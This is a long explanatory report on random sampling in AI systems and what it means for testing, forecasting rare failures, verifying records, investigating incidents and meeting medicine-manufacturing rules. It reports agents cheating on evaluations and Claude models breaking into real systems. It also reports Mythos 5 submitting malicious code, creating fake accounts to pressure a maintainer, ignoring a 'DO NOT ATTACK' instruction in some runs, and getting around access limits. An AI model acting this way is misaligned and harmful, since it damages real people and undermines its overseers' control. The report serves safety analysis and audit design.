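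Regression testing means rerunning old failures after every change to check that they haven't come back. Comparing the new text with the old works only if the system gives the same response to the same request each time. At temperature zero, Larsen got five identical responses for 73.4% of the requests to Llama but only 17.6% of those to Qwen 2.5. A text comparison would have shown a change for most of the Qwen requests even though nobody had changed anything.

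Comparing conclusions avoids most of these false alarms, but the judge can create others. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels for nine of them. At least nine of the 81 apparent changes in Qwen 2.5's behaviour at temperature zero therefore came from the judge, which was sampling at its default temperature. A tester can prevent this by reusing the earlier label whenever the text is unchanged.

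Regression testing takes more runs when a system samples its answers. Suppose a hospital keeps 200 test cases that its system used to fail, and repairs have brought the failure rate on each down to 1%. If the hospital runs each case once after every update, at least one will fail 87% of the time even when nothing has got worse, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. The hospital could instead run each case five times and flag those that fail at least three times. This would raise a false alarm after only about 0.2% of updates and would always catch a case that had gone back to failing every time. But it takes 1,000 runs per update, and it would catch a case whose failure rate had risen to 20% only about 6% of the time.

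### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The users of a popular system send far more inputs than testers can write, and few teams can run even one input 30,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the danger from a much smaller test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. If n prompts have probabilities p_1 to p_n and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

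1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Small probabilities add up. If 10,000 prompts each fail three times in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 95%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. In practice, a few prompts with unusually high probabilities often carry much of the risk, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad those prompts will be in four steps:

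1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. The values of −ln p at these two points are 9.2 and 6.9, a fall of a quarter. On a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

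| Number of prompts | Failure probability to expect from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.02 |

To check the method, the researchers generated large sets of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to provide the instructions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

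The average error in forecasting the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of these larger misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. A company can use such a forecast as a warning that a failure is likely to appear, but it is too rough to set a precise limit on how many users the failure will affect.

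Measuring these probabilities by sampling also requires many answers per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, a method that misses answers giving the same information in different words. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would fail on more than half of its answers.

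A deterministic system that uses greedy decoding to choose between two options picks the unwanted one whenever its probability is above 0.5, so the same measurements can forecast failures in both deterministic and random systems. Jones and colleagues tested this with two-option questions, such as whether a model would accept a change that temporarily shut it down, under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. They used small tests in which no instructions had pushed the unwanted answer above 0.5 to forecast how often this would happen. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 11, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

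The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. Real users may ask about new subjects or change their questions after a refusal, and the forecasts don't account for either.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards the unwanted behaviour, sample from the copy, and correct for how much more often it produces that behaviour. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction requires the probability of the whole answer under both versions, so a hospital could use this method with an open-weight model but usually not with a commercial service.

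### Reading rates and rankings

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, reports results as rates. In one test, an agent can cheat to complete an ordinary task, and the tracker reports the "share of runs in which the agent cheated", averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Both would probably have passed a single run of a typical scenario, and a tester would have learned nothing about the tenfold difference.

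An average can still hide a serious problem. A model that cheats in 20% of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, also averages 0.8%. A hospital whose work resembles that scenario needs to know the rate for that scenario alone.

The average is also uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, but not from a model that scores 3% or 5%. Adding scenarios would probably narrow the interval more than running the same 25 scenarios more times.

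The tracker's tests measure how likely a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are to fail "within one attempt". For chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 1.4%. If every request had a 1.4% chance of succeeding, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 19% of the time. If instead 1.4% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, trying a request 15 times would still work only 1.4% of the time. Both cases produce the same one-attempt rate, so testers have to repeat each request to learn what a persistent user could achieve.

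Rankings can be even less reliable than rates. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits its author's own ranking of eight open models. Each model listed the rules and conditions in a prompt two to five times and was ranked by how closely its lists matched. Sarkar then repeatedly drew random sets of prompts from the original 22 and re-ranked the models on each set. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of these rankings, but the top two kept their places in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The top-ranked model had repeated the task on only three prompts.

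Some prompts had been tested in more than one round, and using a different but equally reasonable rule to combine the rounds changed the scores of four models. Sarkar checked seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that the bottom model was the least repeatable held up fully. The study was small and measured repeatability, not safety, but Gray Swan's cheating test uses a similar number of scenarios. A buyer should probably trust the tracker more to identify very bad models than to choose between two good ones.

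### Testing the system that people will use

A failure rate applies only to the settings that produced it. Miller's warning about testing a sampling system at temperature zero is especially important in red-teaming, because greedy decoding can remove the rare failures that testers are looking for. Conversely, a hospital that samples during tests and then uses greedy decoding in practice may approve a system that usually passes but always fails on a few notes. Testers also have to confirm that the service applies the temperature they set, since some services silently ignore it.

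The standing instructions in the test also have to match those in the released system. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%. With the strictest instructions, the rate fell to 8.5%, though it rose for four models. The study audited 1,518 runs, which works out to one for each combination of model, task and prompt. The overall fall is too large to be luck, but a small rise in one model's 23 runs could be luck. A company that tested a model with the strict prompt and then released it with a plain one would greatly underestimate the cheating.

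Testers also need to check how a model passed. Without the instructions, models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If a triage system finds the answer key during a test, even a thousand correct answers don't show how it would treat a caller.

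When test settings change, the ranking of models may change less than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between two defensible actions, as a measure of their cultural values. The models kept roughly the same order when the researchers changed the role, topic, language or temperature, even when the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A hospital might therefore use someone else's test to shortlist models, but it would have to measure the failure rate in its own set-up.

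It also has to repeat the work whenever the model changes. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's tests, suppliers had withdrawn four of the eight models. A hospital that depended on one of them could have rerun its old failure cases on the replacement, but would have needed new red-teaming to find the replacement's own failures.

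## What incident investigations needed: records, replay and resampling

Red-teaming misses some failures, so a hospital will sometimes have to investigate after its AI triage system has harmed someone. Suppose the system advises a caller with chest pain to book an appointment, and the caller has a heart attack while waiting for it. An investigator needs to know what the system told the caller, why it gave that advice, and whether the hospital's record of the call is accurate.

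A stored copy of the answer shows what the caller read. Rerunning the note is a poor substitute because a sampling system seldom repeats a rare error, and even a greedy system may answer differently after the hospital updates its software.

The investigator can use resampling to find out why the system gave that advice. This means running the recorded request many times, both as it was and with one detail changed, and comparing how often the wrong advice appears. Suppose the caller was 80 and the investigator suspects that age mattered. If the system gives the wrong advice on 30% of runs whatever the age, a single rerun with the age changed to 40 will still give the right advice 70% of the time, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that age was the cause. With 100 runs of each version, a fall from 30% to 10% is about 3.7 times its standard error. With ten runs of each, the same fall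 is barely more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

With greedy decoding, this comparison needs only one run of each version to show whether the advice changes, but the result is harder to interpret. If the model was close to a tie, almost any edit could have changed the advice. The investigator should therefore also edit details that ought not to matter, such as the caller's street, and see whether those edits change the advice too.

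Investigators cannot rely on a model's own reasoning alone to explain its actions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after resampling the runs and studying the models' internal calculations. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model carry on with its task.

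### Checking whether a record is true

A hospital facing a lawsuit might change "appointment" to "emergency" in its files, and a company selling access to a model might secretly run a cheaper version. Inference verification methods check whether an output came from the model and settings its owner claims. An exact rerun can check this only on the same set-up, because the same model and settings may give a different output on another type of GPU.

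Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get round this by never letting the verifier's copy of the model write its own text. Their main method has four steps:

1. Feed the prompt and the whole recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass.
2. At each position, add the random noise that the recorded seed produces, and find the token with the highest total.
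3. If that token differs from the recorded one, measure the gap between their totals.
4. Average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average for honest answers.

Every position starts from the recorded text, so a rounding difference at one token can't throw off the rest. Processing a finished text is also often three to five times as fast as writing it. The gap at each position is

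gap = (z_v + T g_v) − (z_r + T g_r)

where z is a token's score, g is its noise, T is the temperature, v is the verifier's token and r is the recorded one. In the triage example at a temperature of 1, with the logarithms of the probabilities as scores, a seed might give these totals:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "emergency" | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| "appointment" | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
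| "home" | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 |

The seed makes the model choose "appointment", so an unaltered record has a gap of zero. If the hospital has changed the word to "emergency", the gap is 0.79, far larger than the rounding change of 0.125 that swapped two tokens in the BlockLock tests. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that "emergency" was a likely word, and the altered record would seem more plausible than the real one.

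In experiments on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with a version of the AUROC limited to false-alarm rates of at most 1%. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the provider had compressed the model's parameters to four bits each. Compression of the model's stored intermediate results was subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method performed worst on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest comparison answers came from several types of GPU. There, its simple average could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it could when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

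A false alarm rate of 1% is low enough for checking a supplier but too high for accusing a hospital of forgery. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 records, ten of which are false, and the method catches all ten. At that rate it will also flag about 100 honest records, so fewer than one in ten alarms will be real. An alarm therefore justifies examining a record more closely but doesn't prove forgery.

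The experiments also tested deviations throughout a provider's output, not a single altered word. One token's gap of 0.79 almost vanishes when averaged over 500 tokens, so an inspector looking for edits would probably do better to check the largest gaps than the average. A rewritten paragraph should be much easier to spot, because the forger's words would have to match the seed's choices repeatedly.

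No such check can detect cheating by the loan officer who asks until the model approves an application and then files the approval with its genuine seed, because the model did produce that answer. To prevent this, the bank has to fix the seed before anyone sees an answer, for example by computing it from the case number.

The verifier needs the model's parameters and the seed, so a hospital that runs an open-weight model can have its records checked this way, but a customer of Claude can't arrange it alone. Other methods remove one of these requirements and lose something in return:

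- A verifier without the seed can check how probable the recorded tokens were. This takes five to ten times as many samples for some faults, and a provider that uses a compressed model can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.
- A provider can store compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect four-bit compression this way. But a forger could write any text, run it through the right model and store valid fingerprints for it, so the fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text.
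- A provider can issue a mathematical proof of each calculation without revealing the model. One such system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, or about 16 days for a 512-token answer.

For records of closed models, a cheaper safeguard is to send a cryptographic fingerprint of each record to an outside body on the day of the decision. The fingerprint can then be used to detect any later edit, but not to tell whether the record was false when the hospital made it.

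### A fault in choosing tokens

A record can be accurate even when the system it came from was malfunctioning. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed a fault in the software that serves its models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the fault systematically kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

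Those symptoms are visible, but in triage the same fault could produce fluent bad advice. In the example, the probabilities are 0.5 for "emergency", 0.3 for "appointment" and 0.2 for "home". If the fault removes "emergency", the most probable token, "appointment" rises to 0.6 and "home" to 0.4. A sampling system without the fault would also give "appointment" 30% of the time, so one complaint about that answer can't show that the fault occurred.

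Repeated runs would expose the fault quickly if they reached a faulty server. A healthy system that chooses "emergency" half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of never choosing it in ten runs (0.5^10). But if only some of a company's servers have the fault, an engineer's reruns may all go to healthy ones, and the engineer may conclude that the customer was mistaken.

An exact replay would expose the fault only if investigators ran it on an independent, correct implementation with the same seed, where the mismatch would show at once. A replay on the faulty server would reproduce the bad answer, which would give engineers something to debug but could also be mistaken for confirmation that the system works as designed. The same comparison would work for a greedy system, because here the faulty server would always output "appointment" and the correct one "emergency".

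*DiFR*, which has an author at Anthropic, included tests of a milder fault of this kind. For 1% of tokens, the software picked at random from the model's top two or top 32 candidates without weighting them by probability. The verification method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the top-two version when it used a simple average, but worked well once the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps. That is encouraging for companies that can compare their servers with a trusted copy, though the method would not help if the trusted copy contained the same fault.

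### The attack on a software maintainer

Agents pose a different problem for investigators, because much of what determines their behaviour lies outside the model. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

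Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code.

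The stored transcripts showed what the model had done. They also showed that it called the people it attacked "personas", which suggested that it might have taken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for the institute by resampling. Software for long tasks regularly replaces the transcript with a summary to keep the model from running out of room. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

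With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it continued the task instead, the edits did not change how often it attacked. With all 16 edits, it attacked on every run.

That result rules out the simplest version of the "personas" explanation. It also shows why an investigator shouldn't just ask a model what it would do. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

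The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning, but the ban stopped 22 of 25 attacks when the 16 facts alone had stopped none. With so few runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such a ban in the instructions, not in a summary that otherwise describes preparations for an attack, so the experiment may overstate how often the model would disobey an ordinary instruction.

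The model's reasoning was again a poor guide. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that the model's training to complete tasks caused this, but they lack the information about that training to confirm it.

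An exact replay would have added fairly little. With the original seed, settings and tool responses, it could have confirmed that the transcript was complete and that the model produced it. But it would have repeated the same attack without showing how often it happens or what would have prevented it.

Replay does have one technical advantage, which is that the recorded tool responses fit as long as the agent repeats its original actions. Once the agent does something new, no recorded response exists. The researchers couldn't give the model internet access again, so they used a simulator to invent realistic responses. Models sometimes detect that the responses are invented. In a related evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The team left that model out of the incident experiments because its behaviour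 would have been too hard to interpret. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10% of runs, which makes its results more convincing.

### A stand-down that may have been luck

Anthropic's September report on its own incidents contains the clearest case where exact replay would have misled an investigator. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems during an exercise, then realised the systems were real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from points in that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. The original transcript alone, or any number of exact replays, would suggest that the model behaves well once it understands the situation, because it stops every time.

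Resampling also showed that two models that had done similar things responded differently to added evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5, in a separate incident, had uploaded malicious code to the public library from which most Python software is installed. With clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions about which systems are in bounds might therefore fix much of the problem with Opus 4.7, but an operator shouldn't rely on hints to restrain Mythos 5.

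Follow-up questions gave less reliable results. Mythos 5's answers about possible harm were inconsistent, and they contained more admissions when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Investigators can do harm if they rerun an agent carelessly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude acting in ways nobody intended on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic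 judges the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

These descriptions establish what Claude did, but finding out how often the same task would end the same way requires resampling. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions leave outside researchers unable to rerun the cases.

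Even an investigator with every detail could not simply run the task again on the live site. A rerun might submit the sensitive form a second time. If the owner has since repaired the flaw, Claude would also face a different site, and its good behaviour there would prove little.

An exact replay from stored web pages would avoid both problems. The investigator could replay the run until just before Claude submitted the form, intercept the submission, and confirm the record without contacting the site. Resampling Claude's response a hundred times from that confirmed starting point would then show whether the submission was a rare slip or the usual outcome.

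### What an audit trail must hold

The minimum for a system that only gives advice is a complete copy of what went in and what came out. An agent needs much more:

| What to store | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| The full input, including standing instructions and earlier messages | Rerun the request and change one detail at a time |
| The full answer, and the reasoning if the supplier provides it | See what the user saw and what the model wrote before answering |
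| Any summary that replaced earlier text | Restart a long task from the same point |
| Exact model version, serving software and number format | Rerun the right system |
| The temperature, top-p, top-k and seed that the server actually used | Repeat the random draws and verify the record |
| The machine that handled the request and its type of GPU | Trace a fault that affects only some servers |
| Every tool call and its complete response, with times | Follow the agent's actions and give it the same information again |
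| Copies of the pages, files and database entries that the agent read or changed | Rebuild the outside systems as they were |
| The agent's real network access and permissions | Establish what it could reach |
| Who saw the output and what they did next | Separate the model's mistake from a person's |

Operators will find it easiest to neglect the outside systems. Suppose a hospital agent orders penicillin for an allergic patient at about the same time as a nurse adds the allergy to the record. If the log contains only "read patient record", the investigator can't tell whether the model ignored the allergy or never saw it, and those faults need different repairs. A shortened web address causes a similar problem because its owner may later delete or redirect it, so the log should include the final address and the content returned.

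The record of network access has to come from the system the model runs on, because the prompt can be wrong. In the four incidents in Anthropic's September report, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and missed a set that also had access. It did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If each transcript had reliably recorded whether the machine was online, much of this search would have been a simple lookup.

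Stored transcripts also let an organisation look for earlier cases of a problem it has only just recognised. After the July incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Records this complete contain much sensitive information. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts of the incident and gave a larger group redacted copies. This seems a sensible model for hospitals, subject to whatever the law requires them to keep.

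### When the model is no longer available

Investigators can't rerun a model that its supplier has withdrawn, even with a perfect audit trail. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while checking their own work in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They asked ten model configurations to diagnose 1,152 invented patients, changing details such as race and gender while keeping the symptoms the same. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients. An investigator could use the same method, changing one factor at a time, to find out whether a patient's race had affected a diagnosis.

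The researchers had used a temperature of 0.1 and later tested whether a temperature of zero would have given different results. They ran 192 of the descriptions at both settings on eight configurations, and 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs of diagnoses agreed. They couldn't include Claude 3 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 because the exact versions they had used were no longer available. They had collected those models' answers in February 2026 and published the study in September, so the versions became unavailable within about eight months.

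The February answers came from a rerun to correct an error in the temperature setting of the team's original Claude runs. If the team had discovered the error after the models were retired, it could not have corrected those results. The researchers had requested one of the other eight configurations as "mistral-large-latest", a name that doesn't specify a version, so a later rerun might use a new model without any error message.

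McCalla and colleagues also state that when a model diagnoses the two patients in a matched pair differently, the changed demographic details caused the difference. That is too strong for any single pair, because about 2.5% of diagnoses changed between the two temperatures even though the descriptions were identical. This variation is far too small to explain the racial gap across hundreds of descriptions. But investigating a patient's complaint about one diagnosis requires repeated runs of that case on the original model.

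Investigators can't substitute a newer model for the original. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access only to the newer model would have badly underestimated the danger.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of the parameters and the software. One that relies on a commercial model should resample the model's answers for every serious complaint as soon as it arrives, and go through the open cases again when the supplier announces a retirement date. A hundred answers to the original note and a hundred to each altered version will still be useful after the model is retired, but they won't help with an explanation that nobody thought to test in time. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident, which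 suggests that some complaints will come too late for any testing.

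## What regulated industries require

Regulators of hospitals, banks and drug manufacturers make four kinds of demand that affect random sampling in AI systems. They can require identical outputs for identical inputs, validation that someone else could repeat, records that let an inspector trace a decision, or performance within stated limits. Random sampling directly conflicts only with the first. An operator can meet the other three with a sampling system by measuring its error rates and keeping good records.

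### The draft ban in medicine manufacturing

The clearest demand for identical outputs comes from the rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates inside and outside the EU, published a draft on AI, *Annex 22*, for consultation. *Annex 22* covers critical uses, which it defines as uses with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using a model to decide whether to accept or reject a product would usually count as critical.

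A model for such a use must be static, so it can't go on learning while the factory uses it, and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs. The draft therefore concludes that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Factories could still use them for other work, with qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

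The draft doesn't explain why outputs must be identical, but *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) offers a plausible reason. When a factory validates a system, it claims that its test results will still hold later because the system will remain close enough to the one it tested. That claim is easiest to defend if the system is frozen and always gives the same answer.

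The draft excludes language models by name, but this ban doesn't follow from its two conditions, that a model be static and deterministic. A factory can meet both by freezing an open-weight model and running it with greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic, though it will run more slowly. Even a model that samples at random would count as deterministic if the seed were treated as part of the input.

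The condition is also unclear for the models that the draft is meant to allow. Rounding differences can change an image classifier's output, just as they can a language model's. If a factory rejects vials that score above 0.5, and the classifier gives the same vial 0.4998 on one run and 0.5001 on the next, the vial is accepted the first time and rejected the second. The draft doesn't specify whether the score has to be identical or only the decision.

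### What the draft requires of tests and reviewers

Most of the draft's testing rules concern accuracy and would apply equally well to a system that samples its outputs. The factory must describe the inputs it expects, including rare ones, and divide them into subgroups where relevant. It must set the pass mark before testing, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

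Suppose human inspectors at a factory miss 2% of serious defects. To show with 95% confidence that a model does better, the factory would have to test it once on each of 149 randomly chosen defects and find no misses, whether the model's output is deterministic or randomly sampled. To meet the same standard for each of five subgroups, it would need 745 defects. Many factories couldn't set the pass mark because most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, as Drapeau points out.

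The draft also requires test data that nobody used to develop the model. A factory can show this for a frozen language model by collecting its test cases after training has finished, which the draft allows. A report written last month can't have been in the training data of a model released last year, although a very similar older report might have been. Drapeau's argument that buyers can't prove this because they can't inspect the training data is therefore too pessimistic for a frozen model. If the supplier keeps updating the model, the factory would have to collect new cases after each update.

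Confidence scores are harder to obtain. Under the draft, a system should log a score for each classification during testing where applicable, and the factory should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. Drapeau objects that the probability a language model gives its words doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Checking whether several sampled answers agree is an alternative, though it can't catch an error the model repeats every time.

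A factory could also get this signal from a deterministic system. The system could sample five answers to every request, using the same five stored seeds each time, and return "undecided" whenever the answers disagree. On batch-invariant software, identical inputs would always produce identical results, even though each answer was randomly sampled.

The draft allows a factory to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The factory then has to write down the reviewer's responsibilities, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For some uses, the reviewer may have to check every output.

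Checking every output can still miss a serious fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every problem at one site as low or medium risk, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words from its training, such as "sterile", were missing, it gave a low rating.

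Whether that tool was deterministic hardly matters, because the fault lay in what it had learned. A deterministic tool would have repeated the wrong ratings, and random sampling would probably have changed few of them. The reviewers needed to see the ratings together. If 10% of problems at a typical site are high-risk, the chance of seeing none among 50 is about 0.5%, so a simple count of high-risk ratings by site would have alerted them. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

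### The reconsideration

The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency, whose inspectors' group is revising the draft (EMA, 2026). The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, asked regulators in its response to allow models with variable outputs in critical uses when a manufacturer can justify them on the basis of risk (ISPE, 2025). It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree and the draft never defines "direct impact".

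The society argued that common measures of accuracy don't apply to generated text, and suggested others, such as the Brier score. This is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the model gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives a 90% chance of a defect scores 0.01 if there is one and 0.81 if there isn't, so confident mistakes get the worst scores. The Brier score is a useful addition, but the society overstates the problem with common measures. If a language model must answer "accept" or "reject", a factory can count how many defects it misses, just as it would for any other classifier.

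By May 2026, regulators were considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, explained in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether the text's focus could shift from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects patients and products and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks.

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence for that decision. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) focus on guardrails, which are added controls that block or flag bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what should happen when they fail, and how a manufacturer can keep them effective when a supplier changes the underlying model. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of the safeguards.

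EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled representatives of industry and professional associations to lead all six topics, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. The evidence may therefore lean towards what manufacturers want to do, and the drafters will have to look hard for cases where the safeguards failed.

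EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but neither a report nor a revised text seems to have appeared. In February, the agency expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. Bhandari's article still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. A manufacturer planning a new system therefore has to work with a published ban that its drafters may drop. For now, a sampled answer would not be acceptable in a critical use, even with a complete record.

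### The comparison with human inspectors

Critics of the ban point out that medicine factories already rely on people, who don't give identical outputs either. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, compares language models with the inspectors who look for particles and cracks in vials of injectable medicine. An inspector may reject a vial in the morning and accept the same one in the afternoon. Factories deal with this by measuring it, using a method named after Julius Knapp:

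1. Assemble a test set of good and defective vials.
2. Have several inspectors examine every vial many times, without telling them which are defective.
3. Calculate how often they reject each vial.
4. Put the same vials through an inspection machine many times, and accept the machine if it performs at least as well.

The rejection rate for a defective vial is one minus its case-level error rate, so factories have long used the kind of measurement needed for a sampling model. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, data integrity consultant Ulrich Köllisch similarly argues that testers can evaluate a variable system with the statistical methods already used for visual inspection, though they can't compare it with one fixed expected answer.

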